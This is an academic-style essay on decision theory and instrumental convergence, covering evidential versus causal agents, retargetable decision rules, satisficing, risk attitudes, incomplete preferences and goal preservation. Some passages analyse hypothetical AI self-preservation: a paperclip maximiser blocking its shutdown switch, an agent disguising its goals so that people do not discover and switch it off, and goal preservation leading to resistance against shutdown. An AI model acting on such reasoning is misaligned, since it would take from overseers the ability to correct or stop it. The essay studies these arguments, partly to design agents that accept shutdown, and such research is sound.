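The commenter was right that we learn nothing about resources from the case. Neither the prize game nor Russian roulette has a predictor. But Gallow couldn't have used just any sequence of decisions to illustrate the distinction, because the two kinds of agent act the same way in most ordinary ones.

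### When the two ways of choosing agree

For an agent that maximises expected utility over a finite series of decisions, three conditions are enough to guarantee that the best plan is one it will still want to follow:

1. Its utilities don't change along the way.
2. It updates by conditionalisation, which means that its new probability for anything is its old probability given what it has learned.
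3. Its acts are no evidence about the state of the world, apart from what they cause.

Suppose the agent's utilities are not stable in the game where four prizes are now worth 6, 2, 9 and 5 to it. On the third day its tastes will change, and it will prefer the fourth prize to the third. A resolute chooser still waits for the third prize and takes it. A sophisticated chooser foresees that if it waits, it will end up with the fourth prize, which it now values at 5, so it takes the first prize, worth 6, on the first day.

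The second condition can fail if the agent forgets things or changes its mind for no reason. Suppose the paperclip maker has to wait a day before it can search for steel. It puts the chance of finding some at 80%, which makes the search worth 128 paperclips, against 100 for production. But it foresees that by tomorrow, without any new evidence, it will put the chance at 50% and value the search at only 95. A resolute chooser will search anyway, while a sophisticated chooser knows that it won't and would sacrifice up to 28 paperclips to make sure it did.

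If all three conditions hold, a plan's expected utility is a weighted average of the expected utilities the agent will assign to it after each thing it might learn, and the weights don't depend on what the agent does afterwards. Replacing any part of the plan with a choice that will look better at the time therefore improves the whole plan, so the best plan already contains the choices that will look best later. This is why both kinds of agent waited for a later prize with probability 9/10.

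Pay for Ignorance breaks only the third condition. The agent's utilities are stable and it learns normally, but whether it pays the single paperclip is evidence about whether it has the 100. Wells observes something similar in his own cases, where an evidentialist wants to bind itself even though it expects to stay rational, lose no information and keep its values.

The restriction to finite series matters too. Wells notes that Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne have described infinite sequences of decisions in which it seems rational for an agent to make sure it won't behave rationally.

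### Free information that an evidentialist would pay to avoid

Information seemed to be one of the easiest convergent instrumental goals to defend, because an agent can always ignore what it learns for free. A sophisticated evidentialist can't rely on ignoring it. In Wells's case Viewcomb, you face Newcomb's problem but can look inside the opaque box before choosing, and you have to pay if you'd rather not look. An evidentialist knows that it would take both boxes after looking, whatever it saw. If the predictor is right 90% of the time, looking therefore leads to an expected

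0.1 × $1,001,000 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $101,000

If the evidentialist doesn't look, it takes one box and expects $900,000. It would pay up to $799,000 to keep the box closed. A causalist looks and then takes both boxes.

This is an exception to a 1967 theorem by the statistician I. J. Good, which implies that gathering more evidence before a decision is always rational if it uses almost no resources. It is also an exception to the commenter's claim that convergence would appear under any decision theory, at least if information is among the things that agents converge on. The exception is limited to Newcomb-like problems, and the evidentialist avoids the information only because of how it would act after learning it.

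A second case from Wells, Newcomb Coin Toss, shows where the usual reasoning about information goes wrong. Someone tosses a fair coin and puts either a $6,000 cheque or a $4,000 invoice in a box. You can have the box for free or buy it for $3,000. The contents are the same either way, so you should take it for free.

Wells then adds a predictor and a light. If the box contains the cheque and the predictor expected you to take it for free, the light is on. If it contains the invoice and the predictor expected you to buy, the light is off. In the other two cases, a second coin toss decides. You will see the light before choosing unless you pay $2,000 not to. With a perfectly reliable predictor, an evidentialist calculates these values:

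| What it knows | Buy the box | Take it for free |
| --- | --- | --- |
| It has not seen the light | −$2,000 | $1,000 |
| The light is on | $3,000 | $2,667 |
| The light is off | −$3,667 | −$4,000 |

Before seeing the light, the agent prefers not to buy the box. Afterwards it prefers to buy, whether the light is on or off. If the light is on, for example, buying the box means that the predictor expected a purchase, and the only case where the light is on and a purchase was expected is one where the cheque is inside.

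Buying is better whether the light is on or off, but worse on average, because the chance that the light is on depends on what the agent will do next. If the agent is going to take the box for free, the light is on three times out of four, and the average is 3/4 × $2,667 − 1/4 × $4,000 = $1,000. If it is going to buy, the light is on one time out of four, and the average is 1/4 × $3,000 − 3/4 × $3,667 = −$2,000.

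A sophisticated evidentialist foresees all this. It pays the $2,000 to avoid seeing the light and then takes the box for free, so it loses $1,000 on average. A causalist looks at the light, takes the box for free whatever it sees, and gains $1,000 on average.

In both of Wells's cases, the evidentialist pays to stop itself from making a later choice that it already disapproves of. Isaacs and Levinstein describe a stranger case, where no later choice is at stake. Captors toss a fair coin and will torture their prisoner, John, if it lands tails. John sees a light in each of two rounds, and the captors erase his memory after the first. Each light is 90% likely to be green if the coin landed heads and 90% likely to be red if it landed tails. Whenever he sees red, he can pay $1 to make sure that any later light is red. He is certain that he will make the same choice every time he sees red.

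If John doesn't pay, the red light means a 90% chance of torture. If he does pay, he may be in a sequence of two red lights, the second of which adds no information, so his chance of torture is still 90%. Or he may have seen green first and then red, which cancel out and leave it at 50%. His overall estimate if he pays is between 50% and 90%, so paying is evidence of a lower chance of torture, and an evidentialist pays. Causal and functional decision theorists don't, since the dollar has no effect on the coin.

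Isaacs and Levinstein acknowledge that their argument depends on a disputed view about how to update after possible memory loss, and it fails on one rival view. But if they are right, an evidentialist might spend resources on making its own evidence worse even when there is no predictor.

### Do evidentialists end up poorer?

An agent that keeps paying to remain ignorant will have less to spend on its goals, which raises the question of which decision theory leaves agents with more. One-boxers usually win about a million dollars in Newcomb's problem and two-boxers about a thousand. In a standard argument, defenders of one-boxing ask two-boxers why they aren't rich if they are so rational. *Frankfurt cases and the Newcomb Problem* (Ahmed 2019) explains the standard reply, which is that the two-boxers who made a thousand never had an opportunity to make more, because the opaque box in front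 of them was empty.

Wells accepts that reply and tries to use the argument against evidentialists. In his Newcomb Coin Toss case, a fair coin decides whether the box holds the cheque or the invoice, so everyone has the same opportunities. Evidentialists still end up poorer on average, and he thinks the best explanation is that their theory gives irrational advice.

One objection is that evidentialists lose money only because they can't bind themselves. A resolute evidentialist, or one with a proxy to carry out its instructions, would refuse to pay the $2,000, take the box for free and do as well as a causalist. Wells answers that the causalists in his example can't bind themselves either, so that inability can't explain why they do better. This is fair if both agents have to be sophisticated choosers. But then the loss comes from combining evidential decision theory with sophisticated choice,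 and someone who wanted to keep evidential decision theory could give up sophisticated choice instead.

Arif Ahmed defends evidentialism in *Equal Opportunities in Newcomb's Problem and Elsewhere* (2020), arguing that Wells has not described a decision problem in which Wells's main claim is true. According to Ahmed, Wells's example could stand for any of four problems, and evidentialists do at least as well as causalists in each. He also offers a case where causalists end up with less than evidentialists despite having the same opportunities. Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, summarises the complaint as being that the comparison isn't like for like, because the evidentialist and the causalist each expect at the first stage to use a different theory later, and so have different evidence about what will happen.

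Weatherson replies that the same is true of Newcomb's problem. The one-boxer believes that its opaque box is full, and the two-boxer believes that its own is empty. If a comparison is unfair when agents have different beliefs about their own choices, then evidentialists can't appeal to their winnings in Newcomb's problem either.

He also describes a game that avoids the complaint. A player sees the result of a fair coin toss and says "up" or "down". A very accurate predictor, which has already forecast what the player would say after each result, hears the answer and tries to guess the coin. The player's payoffs are:

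| Coin and answer | Predictor guesses heads | Predictor guesses tails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Heads, up | 40 | 400 |
| Heads, down | 0 | 0 |
| Tails, up | 40 | 28 |
| Tails, down | 0 | 44 |

Everyone says "up" after heads. After tails, an evidentialist reasons that if it says "down", the predictor will have expected this and will guess tails, which yields 44. If it says "up", the predictor will have expected "up" either way and will have to guess at random, which yields 34 on average. So it says "down" and averages 42 over the whole game. Gallow has defended a version of causal decision theory that recommends "up" after both heads and tails. The predictor then has to guess at random, and the agent averages 127.

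Weatherson doesn't conclude that evidentialism is wrong. If we reduce the 400 to anything below 60, the evidentialist becomes richer than the causalist, even though that payoff is irrelevant once the coin has landed tails and neither theory's advice depends on it at that point. He takes this to show that evidentialists can't use average winnings as an argument. Causalists can't either, since which theory looks profitable depends on the case.

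He also notes that causalists disagree among themselves. They all say you should take an act that does better whatever the prediction was, but they give at least four different answers when the better act depends on the prediction. So we sometimes can't tell what an agent will do even if we know it is a causalist.

### Leaving a thousand dollars behind

Both sides in each of these disputes accept that money is useful. Suppose Newcomb's boxes hold steel: a tonne in the transparent box, and either a thousand tonnes or nothing in the opaque one. A paperclip maker that takes only the opaque box leaves a tonne behind because it expects to get a thousand tonnes that way, so its choice doesn't show that it has little interest in resources. A paperclip maker that takes both boxes also wants as much steel as possible, but it disagrees about which act yields more, because it believes that leaving the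 tonne can't get it any extra.

The general prediction that agents will pursue resources does not require a particular answer to Newcomb's problem. A prediction that an agent will take some particular resource may require one, if somebody rewards agents that leave it alone. The answer could matter a lot when agents that can predict each other bargain over resources. An agent might also have a reason to rewrite its decision procedure, since an evidentialist that expected to face Newcomb Coin Toss every month would do better by becoming a causalist each time.

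## Must the agent maximise expected utility?

Evidential, causal and functional decision theorists all say that an agent should maximise expected utility, and the formal results on power assume that it does. Tarsney calls this "undeniably a substantive assumption", though it concerns only how agents pursue their goals, not what those goals are. Thorstad mentions that one could object to many arguments for instrumental convergence because they rely on this assumption, but he does not pursue the objection.

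People don't always maximise expected utility. They sometimes rent the first decent flat they see, or put off work they know would benefit them. We can relax the assumption piece by piece and check whether agents with randomly drawn goals still tend to keep their options open and gather resources.

### Retargetable decision rules

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) proves that the tendency to keep options open does not require optimal choice. It describes a decision rule as a function that takes in some setting, such as a utility function, and gives the probability that the agent brings about an outcome in a given set. The rule is retargetable from a small set of outcomes A to a larger set B if some swap of labels turns every setting that makes A more likely than B into one that makes B more likely than A.

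Suppose there are n such swaps, and no two of them ever lead to the same setting. Then, by Theorem 3.6, for any setting, at least n times as many of its rearrangements favour B as favour A. This holds because the swaps turn each rearrangement that favours A into n different ones that favour B, and no two rearrangements that favour A share any of these.

Their example is a game of Pac-Man with three possible endings: a ghost eats the player, or the player reaches a cherry or an apple. Utilities of 10, 5 and 0 can be assigned to these endings in six ways. A utility maximiser reaches fruit in four of the six cases, and so does an agent that minimises its utility. A satisficer, which picks at random among the endings that meet some threshold, also reaches fruit in four of the six cases on average. With a threshold of 3, it always chooses fruit in the two cases where death has a utility of 0,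 and it chooses fruit half the time in the other four.

Turner and Tadepalli prove similar results for agents that make mistakes but choose better outcomes more often than worse ones, for agents that consider a few random options and take the best, and for "quantilizers", which choose at random from the top fraction of their options. Their Theorem A.13 covers any decision rule that depends only on the expected utilities of the available lotteries. It requires that B contain n copies of A, and that the swaps that produce those copies leave the full set of available lotteries unchanged.

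Even an agent that ignored its utility function and picked one of the three endings at random would reach fruit two times out of three. This happens because the agent can bring about whichever ending it selects, and more of the endings require staying alive. Neither maximising nor wanting anything in particular explains the result. Turner and Tadepalli distinguish choosing an ending at random from acting at random, since driving to a random destination differs from turning the steering wheel randomly.

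Some decision rules are not retargetable. For example, an agent that always lets the ghost eat it will do so whatever its utility function is. A learning algorithm may also fail to be retargetable because it isn't good enough at learning. DQN, a well-known method for training game-playing agents, never learned to leave the first room of the game Montezuma's Revenge, so no reward placed outside that room could have led it to leave.

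What the agent is choosing among also matters. Turner and Tadepalli imagine that the player in Montezuma's Revenge will die unless its first move is down. If the agent assigns a reward to each of the five possible first moves and takes the best, a theorem predicts that most assignments lead it to choose another move and die. The same theorem predicts that if its rewards belong to the screens it might see much later, most assignments lead it to move down, because it can reach far more screens alive.

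In an online post about the paper, also called *Parametrically retargetable decision-makers tend to seek power*, Turner described optimal policies as a red herring for the problem of aligning AI systems. He thought the newer result had a better chance of applying to real agents. A commenter on the post pointed out that we can't treat "most settings favour this" as a ranking. Suppose three options score as follows under three settings:

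| | Setting 1 | Setting 2 | Setting 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Option X | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Option Y | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Option Z | 2 | 3 | 1 |

X beats Y in two settings out of three, Y beats Z in two, and Z beats X in two. The commenter proposed adding up each option's scores across the settings instead, which makes such a cycle impossible, and thought many of the main results would still hold.

### Settling for something good enough

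Satisficers seem safer than maximisers because they don't try to get as much as possible. In the game of ten prizes, where the agent can take today's prize or wait for tomorrow's, a satisficer might count half of all prizes as acceptable. Suppose it lists the ten plans and picks at random among those that lead to an acceptable prize. It then waits on the first day with probability 9/10, the same as a maximiser, because each plan is equally likely to be picked and nine of the ten start with waiting.

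But a satisficer could also take the first acceptable prize it is offered. This agent waits only if the first prize is unacceptable:

| Share of prizes that are acceptable | Chance of waiting if it picks among acceptable plans | Chance of waiting if it takes the first acceptable prize |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 90% | 90% |
| 50% | 90% | 50% |
| 90% | 90% | 10% |

(If no prize is acceptable, the first agent picks any plan at random and the second ends up with the tenth prize.)

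Both agents have the same standard of success, but they search for a plan differently. The second agent's rule is not retargetable towards waiting. If all ten prizes are acceptable, it takes the first one, and it would do the same however we rearranged the prizes' utilities. Adding prizes doesn't make it wait more often either. With a hundred prizes, of which half are acceptable, the first agent waits 99% of the time and the second still waits half the time.

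The second agent's choice depends on the order in which it considers its plans. If it considered them in a random order and stopped at the first acceptable one, it would again wait 90% of the time. But for an agent that needs steel, using what is already in the warehouse is probably one of the first plans it would think of, and seizing a mine one of the last. If it stops at the first plan that is good enough, it will gather resources less often than we would expect from counting acceptable plans.

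### Refusing certain kinds of act

Tarsney considers an agent that is unlikely to seek power even when doing so would maximise its expected utility. This is stronger than an aversion to seeking power that is part of the agent's utility function. He is unsure whether such preferences must be "non-consequentialist". He expects the weaker kinds of convergence to hold despite such preferences, as long as an attraction to power is as likely as an aversion to it.

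In the prize game, suppose the utilities come from a normal distribution, and half the agents lose one standard deviation of utility if they wait, while the other half gain the same amount. The first group waits about 66% of the time and the second about 98%, so on average they wait 82% of the time instead of 90%. If the loss or gain is three standard deviations, the average falls to 55%. It approaches 50% as these attitudes to waiting get stronger, because the first group then almost never waits and the second almost always does, whatever the prizes are.

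Balanced attitudes therefore weaken the bias without reversing it, which supports Tarsney's view. But this depends on the balance, because if every agent had an aversion to waiting of three standard deviations, they would wait only about 10% of the time. An absolute refusal to wait would work like the rule of always letting the ghost win, and rearranging the utilities of the prizes would not affect it.

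### Caution about risk

Many people would rather have $100 for certain than an even chance of $200 or nothing. An expected utility maximiser can share this preference if the second hundred dollars is worth less to it than the first. The philosopher Lara Buchak's risk-weighted utility theory allows a further kind of caution, in which agents give extra weight to the worse outcomes themselves. For a lottery with two outcomes, the value is

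worse utility + r(p) × (better utility − worse utility)

Here p is the probability of the better outcome, and the function r describes the agent's attitude to risk. If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. A cautious agent might use r(p) = p².

In the original steel example, the agent chose between 100 paperclips for certain and a search that would yield 150 if it succeeded and 40 if it failed. The break-even chance of success was about 55%, but for the cautious agent it is 74%.

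This caution breaks Gallow's Proposition 3, under which an agent with randomly drawn goals is equally likely to prefer either of two acts. Suppose one act has a certain result, the other has two equally likely results, and all three utilities are drawn independently from a uniform distribution. The cautious agent prefers the gamble only about 42% of the time. Flipping its utilities no longer reverses its preference, because it still gives extra weight to whichever result is now worse. Such agents are generally biased against uncertain ventures, and gathering resources is often uncertain.

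They may also refuse free information, without any predictor of the kind that leads evidentialists to refuse it. Suppose the chance that the search succeeds is 70%, and there is also a 50% chance that a shipment of steel is on its way. If it is, the agent will make 150 paperclips whatever it does. It can find out about the shipment for free before it chooses. With r(p) = p², the values are:

| What the agent knows | Start production | Search |
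| --- | --- | --- |
| It hasn't found out | 112.5 | 119.5 |
| No shipment is coming | 100 | 93.9 |
| A shipment is coming | 150 | 150 |

The agent searches if it doesn't find out whether a shipment is coming, but starts production if it learns that none is. A sophisticated chooser predicts this, so it expects that finding out would leave it with either 150 or 100 paperclips, with equal probability. It values that gamble at 112.5 and would give up nearly seven paperclips to stay ignorant. A resolute chooser can accept the information and search anyway. An expected utility maximiser doesn't have this problem, because it would search whether or not it knew that no shipment was coming.

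The cautious agent still waits for a later prize 90% of the time in the prize game, because its caution matters only when plans are risky, and each plan in this game leads to one prize for certain.

### Putting things off

Turner and colleagues assume that an agent discounts the future at a constant rate. Suppose instead that an agent values today's rewards in full and any later reward at half, whether it comes tomorrow or in ten years. It can have a reward of 6 tomorrow or 10 in two days. Today these are worth 3 and 5, so it prefers to wait for the 10. Tomorrow the 6 will be worth 6 and the 10 will still be worth 5, so it will take the 6.

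A sophisticated chooser knows this in advance, and would give up as much as 2 today to remove the option of taking 6 tomorrow. Such an agent can be better off with fewer options, even though its discounting formula never changes.

The same agent might never gather resources at all. Suppose a search for steel costs 6 on the day the agent does it and yields 10 the day after:

- Searching today is worth −6 + 10/2 = −1.
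- Searching tomorrow is worth −6/2 + 10/2 = 2.

So the agent would like to search tomorrow. When tomorrow comes, the calculation is the same, and the agent puts the search off again. If it predicts its own choices, it realises that it will never search, but searching today still isn't worthwhile. It would pay up to 2 for a device that forced it to search tomorrow. A resolute chooser could plan to search tomorrow and then do so.

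This agent counts a reward in a thousand days as much as one tomorrow, so it cares about the distant future more than most agents with a constant discount factor do. That isn't enough to make it gather steel. An agent with a constant discount factor above 0.6 would search immediately, but the halving agent would do so only if the steel were worth more than 12.

### Preferences with gaps

Given any two lotteries, an agent that maximises expected utility prefers one or is indifferent between them. Elliott Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, describes agents for which neither is always true. Someone choosing between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album might have no preference, and might still have none if a dollar were added to the egg. If they were indifferent, as they would be between two pots that each hold ten dollar bills, the extra dollar would make them prefer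 the option it was added to. Thornley calls a lack of preference that isn't indifference a preferential gap. An agent with even one such gap isn't an expected utility maximiser.

Thornley has also proposed building agents with gaps between earlier and later shutdown, so that they won't resist when people switch them off. To see how this could work, suppose people will switch off a paperclip maker either tonight or in a year, and it can spend one paperclip's worth of steel to block tonight's attempt:

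| | Paperclips if shutdown comes tonight | Paperclips if it comes in a year | Chance that it comes tonight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leave the switch alone | 100 | 30,000 | 90% |
| Block the switch | 99 | 29,999 | 10% |

An agent that maximises the expected number of paperclips blocks the switch, because it expects 27,009 paperclips if it does and 3,090 if it doesn't. Now suppose the agent has a gap in its preferences between any outcome with shutdown tonight and any outcome with shutdown in a year, so that it doesn't prefer the later date however many more paperclips that would bring. Blocking the switch leaves this agent with one fewer paperclip whether shutdown comes tonight or in a year.

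The agent also needs a rule against acts that leave it worse off at every possible shutdown time, because the gap alone doesn't determine what it will do. With that rule, it leaves the switch alone. It would still pick up some nearby steel if doing so gave it more paperclips by tonight and more in a year, without affecting when shutdown came. So the agent could want resources without trying to survive, although the usual arguments for instrumental convergence predict both.

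### Would exploitation force agents to maximise?

There is a well-known argument that capable agents will maximise expected utility. Suppose an agent prefers apples to pears, pears to plums and plums to apples, and will pay a penny to trade up each time. After three trades it has the fruit it started with and three pennies fewer. Decision theorists call this a money pump. Omohundro tried to derive expected utility maximisation from the requirement that an agent have no such vulnerabilities. Later writers claimed that "coherence theorems" show that any agent that can't be described as maximising expected utility is liable to pursue a strategy when a clearly better one is available. They concluded that capable agents will maximise expected utility, since they would avoid such losses.

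Thornley replies that no theorem establishes this. The one that writers cite most often, by von Neumann and Morgenstern, proves that we can represent an agent as an expected utility maximiser if and only if its preferences meet four conditions:

- Completeness: it can compare any two lotteries.
- Transitivity: if it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
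- Independence: if it prefers X to Y, it still does when we mix each of them with the same third lottery in the same proportions.
- Continuity: if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, some mixture of X and Z is better than Y and some other mixture is worse.

The theorem is not about losses. The cautious paperclip maker breaks the third condition, since its preference between searching and production reverses when we mix in an even chance of a shipment. Other theorems concern losses but don't show that an agent must maximise expected utility. Dutch book arguments show that an agent whose degrees of belief break the rules of probability will accept bets that are certain to lose money, but these arguments put no conditions on its preferences. The complete class theorem links expected utility to avoiding inferior policies, but it assumes completeness and transitivity.

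There are also money-pump arguments for completeness, but Thornley thinks an agent can escape them. Suppose an agent has the egg and a dollar. Someone offers to swap these for the album, and then to swap the album for the egg alone. The agent's preferences allow it to accept or refuse each offer, and accepting both would leave it a dollar poorer. It can avoid the loss by never choosing anything it likes less than an option it has already turned down. So once it has traded the egg and the dollar for the album, it keeps the album.

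Thornley proves that this policy never makes the agent act against its preferences if the agent has transitive strict preferences, knows which trades are coming, and can predict its own choices. Such an agent moves on to a later choice only if at least one result there is no worse than what it gave up. Under this policy, the agent's choices depend on its past, whereas the agents in Tarsney's model rank their future prospects regardless of what they did before.

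One commenter thought Thornley was too strict about the word "theorem". The commenter proved that an agent's preferences aren't circular if it can name a price for moving from any possible world to any other, and no series of moves can return it to its starting world with less money. Thornley accepted the proof but pointed out that ruling out circular preferences doesn't establish expected utility maximisation. The commenter agreed, and had already noted that the proof assumes complete preferences, since the agent can price every move. The commenter also thought that an argument for AI risk can't rest on coherence theorems alone, because it must first show that AI systems will have goals. The commenter thought there were plausible arguments that they will.

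Wentworth and Lorell offer a different defence in *Why Not Subagents?*. They argue that an agent with incomplete preferences can do better by its own standards if it commits to more complete ones. Suppose an agent has a small anchovy pizza. It would prefer a large anchovy pizza, but it has no preference between a mushroom pizza and an anchovy pizza of either size. It could swap its pizza for a mushroom one and then swap that for a large anchovy. If it refuses any trade that it doesn't clearly prefer, it turns down the first swap and keeps the small pizza, so it has a reason to make its preferences more complete.

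In a reply to *Why Not Subagents?*, Thornley objects that its argument covers only one way of choosing with incomplete preferences, which he calls a myopic veto rule. He seems right about the pizzas, because an agent that looks two trades ahead can see that a large anchovy pizza is available and make both swaps without first filling the gap in its preferences. So Wentworth and Lorell's argument gives a short-sighted agent a reason to complete its preferences, but that agent could instead learn to plan ahead and keep them incomplete.

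Thoma (2017), in *Advice for the Steady*, questions whether money pumps show anything about rational agents in general. An agent with circular preferences could stop trading at the crucial moment or change its preferences temporarily. She argues that these responses are irrational only for an agent that wants its choices to be stable over time and across situations. She also argues that only such an agent must satisfy the condition that risk-weighted agents violate. This is a particular problem for the argument about AI, because randomly drawn goals need not include a desire for stability. Replying that stability is useful for most goals would use instrumental convergence to defend one of its own premises.

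Tarsney also doubts that optimisation would remove every agent that doesn't maximise expected utility, and cites Thornley and the philosopher Adam Bales as critics of that idea. A money pump also works only if somebody offers the agent the right series of trades, so an agent that never meets such a person loses nothing by having gaps or circles in its preferences.

Even if the exploitation argument worked, it would show little about whether an agent would seek resources. It concerns whether the agent's choices fit some utility function, and almost any pattern of behaviour fits one if utilities can be assigned to whole histories. An agent that avoids every money pump might still prefer, above everything else, to leave resources untouched.

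## Does self-improvement follow from the same assumptions?

An agent can improve its prospects by changing itself as well as by acquiring resources. It could learn to think better, protect its final goals from change, or rewrite its decision rule. Omohundro and Bostrom expected agents with most goals to do the first two. The argument for each kind of self-change needs different assumptions, and Newcomb's problem matters much only for the third.

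### Free information

The usual argument for wanting better knowledge is I. J. Good's theorem, the one that evidentialists violate when they pay to keep a box closed. By this theorem, free information never lowers an agent's expected utility. Let e stand for each thing the agent might learn, and EU(A | e) for the expected utility of act A once the agent has learned it. Then

max over A of Σ P(e) × EU(A | e) ≤ Σ P(e) × max over A of EU(A | e)

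On the left, the agent chooses one act and sticks to it whatever turns out to be true. On the right, it learns e first and then chooses the best act given e. It could still choose the same act every time, so it can't do worse. It does better if something it might learn would change its choice.

Take the paperclip maker with a 50% chance of finding steel. Production is worth 100 paperclips and a search 95, so without further information it starts production. Now suppose a free survey tells it whether there is steel, and is equally reliable whether or not there is any:

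| Accuracy of the survey | Value of searching after good news | Expected paperclips with the survey |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 52% | 97.2 | 100 |
| 80% | 128 | 114 |
| 100% | 150 | 125 |

The 52% survey is worth nothing, because production is still the better choice even after a favorable result. The perfect survey is worth 25 paperclips, so the agent would give up almost that many to get it.

The theorem requires the agent to maximise expected utility, update by conditionalisation and trust itself to choose well afterwards. The agent's upcoming action must also provide no evidence about the facts it is investigating. None of these conditions requires a particular goal, but the theorem also assumes that the information is free, which does depend on the agent's goals because the agent must not mind the act of looking.

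Suppose an agent must choose between two acts in a world with two equally likely states, and it can find out the state before it acts. Suppose also that its utilities depend only on the act and the state, and that we draw the four utilities independently from a normal distribution. Half of all such agents prefer the same act in both states, so they are indifferent to looking. The other half prefer different acts in the two states, so they want to look. If indifferent agents toss a coin, 75% of all agents look. If agents can also care about whether they looked, and each history has an independent utility, about 58% look.

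### Better thinking

Good's theorem is about evidence, and a faster mind doesn't by itself have more evidence. It draws more conclusions from the evidence it has. The formal results on power assume an agent that always finds the best plan, so the agent can't gain by becoming better at planning. The commenter on Gallow's draft recognised this when proposing a world in which agents could improve their intelligence. The commenter wrote that we would have to model a bounded agent, meaning one with limited ability to calculate, to represent the benefit.

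Tarsney treats both cognitive enhancement and information as clear ways to increase an agent's power to achieve its goals. That is reasonable for a bounded agent. For example, an agent might face four levers, each leading to a different outcome. It has enough evidence to work out which lever does what, but the calculation is too hard for it. If it pulls a lever now, it gets each outcome with probability 1/4. If it improves itself first, it can do the calculation and choose the outcome it likes best. With utilities of 10, 6, 3 and 1, this raises its expected utility from 5 to 10. Any agent that doesn't value all four outcomes equally would gain some expected utility.

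As with information, the bias is weaker if agents can care about the improvement itself. If we draw separate utilities for each outcome with and without the improvement, the agent improves itself about 89% of the time.

Gallow raises the difficulty that an agent doesn't know what choices it will make once it is cleverer, so enhancement seems to leave more up to chance, and by his Proposition 4 that counts against it. The lever example shows that this depends on what the agent can't predict. Before the improvement, the agent can't tell which lever it will pull, but it knows which outcome it will get. Similarly, a weak chess player who hands the game to a grandmaster can't predict the moves but can be fairly sure of the result.

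Gallow could answer that histories include the agent's acts, so the agent might care which lever it pulls. But if each combination of lever and outcome has an independent utility, the agent still improves itself about 86% of the time. It loses little from the unpredictability of its moves compared with what it gains from choosing well.

His point is stronger if the agent can't be sure what its improved self will want. If it expected that self to choose in a way unrelated to its present goals, it would be no more likely to improve itself than not, like the agent that expected to pick its prize at random. Most cases are presumably in between. Suppose an upgrade would let the paperclip maker find out for certain whether there is steel, but might damage its goals so badly that it makes no paperclips. With a 50% chance of steel, the upgrade raises its expected total from 100 to 125 if nothing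 goes wrong, so it would accept up to a 20% risk of damage. With an 80% chance of steel, the upgrade raises the total only from 128 to 140, so it would accept up to about a 9% risk.

Better thinking can also make other resources more useful. Gallow points out that a longer list of options takes more deliberation, so it isn't irrational to prefer a curated list. An agent that can compare options more quickly has less reason to prefer a short one.

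### Keeping the same goals

The argument for protecting one's goals is that an agent whose goals change will stop working towards the old ones. Tarsney's example is a powerful agent that switches from maximising the number of paperclips to minimising it, which will probably result in fewer paperclips. His theorems can't test this argument, though, because they assume the agent will keep maximising the same utility function whatever it does.

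Gallow tests it with a small decision. An agent first decides whether to keep its desires or change them, and then chooses between two outcomes, which we can call A and B. If it changes its desires, it will prefer B. There are four histories:

- it keeps its desires and gets A;
- it keeps its desires and gets B;
- it changes its desires and gets A;
- it changes its desires and gets B.

A sophisticated chooser knows that it will never reach the third history, so it compares the fourth with the better of the first two. Gallow concludes that the agent is more than 50% likely to keep its desires. If the utilities come independently from the same distribution, the fourth history is the best of the remaining three with probability 1/3, so the agent keeps its desires with probability 2/3. With ten outcomes to choose from instead of two, the probability is 10/11.

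The reason is the same as in the game of ten prizes. If the agent keeps its desires, the later choice will serve the goals it has now, and if it changes them, the later choice will serve something else. Unlike the prize game, however, this decision separates sophisticated agents from resolute ones:

| What the agent expects to do if it changes its desires | Chance that it keeps them |
| --- | --- |
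| Choose B, because its new desires favour B | 67% |
| Choose A or B with equal probability, because it can't predict its new desires | 70% |
| Carry out whichever plan it makes now | 50% |

An agent in the last row can change its desires and still get A, so all four histories are available, and it keeps its desires in two of them. It has no general reason to protect its goals, because they no longer determine what it does. This requires its commitment to outlast its desires, which a mere resolution might not do. A device that forced the later choice would have the same effect. So the bias towards keeping one's goals depends on how an agent handles sequences of choices, even though the example has no predictor.

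Gallow also describes an agent that does better by letting its goals change. It repeatedly chooses between two buttons, and at first its only goal is to press the left one as many times as possible. Pressing left changes its goal to pressing the right button as often as possible, and pressing right gives it the goal of pressing left. To keep its original goal, it would have to keep pressing the right button, which it doesn't want to do.

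With nine presses, an agent that predicts its later choices will press left five times in total if it starts with left, and four times if it starts with right. Gallow is therefore correct that it should press left and lose its goal. (With an even number of presses, it is indifferent.) But the agent accepts the change to its goal only because pressing left causes it. If it could spend one turn disabling the mechanism that alters its goals, it could press left on all eight remaining turns instead of five. It therefore has a reason to preserve its goal, but the original example gives it no good way to do so.

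Other agents could have a stronger reason to change their goals. A commenter in an online discussion of goal preservation suggested that a paperclip maximiser might alter its goals if people would otherwise discover what it wanted and switch it off. Judged by its current goals, a successor that made some paperclips by accident would be better than no successor.

Gallow calls desire preservation the most plausible item on Bostrom's list. He accepts that it might lead an agent to resist people who wanted to shut the agent down and change its desires. But he doesn't think this makes the agent likely to eliminate people, since they may threaten some of its desires and help with others.

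### The timing problem

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, deny that instrumental rationality requires an agent to keep its goals. They distinguish means-rationality, which is adopting suitable means to one's ends, from ends-rationality, which is choosing one's ends for good reasons. Instrumental convergence is supposed to follow from means-rationality alone. They argue that an agent that gives up a goal doesn't violate means-rationality, because there is no time when it both has the goal and fails to take a means the goal requires.

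A critic of the paper adapted one of its examples. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take her two days. Unless she presses a button on the first day, she will lose this goal overnight and never finish. She paints all day but doesn't press the button. According to Southan, Ward and Semler, she is not instrumentally irrational on either day, because she works on her goal on the first day and no longer has it when she stops painting on the second.

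We can understand instrumental rationality as a ban on certain combinations of attitudes. An abstract on PhilArchive gives the example of someone who intends to pass a test, believes that passing requires an intention to study, and doesn't intend to study. This person can resolve the conflict by deciding to study or by giving up on the test. If giving up an end is an acceptable way to restore consistency, a rule of consistency can't require people to keep their ends.

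The critic replied that Marian is irrational when she decides not to press the button. She still wants the wall to be blue, and she knows it won't be unless she presses the button. Means-rationality requires her to take the necessary means to her goal, and keeping the goal is one of them. It makes no difference that she will have stopped caring by the time the wall is left unpainted.

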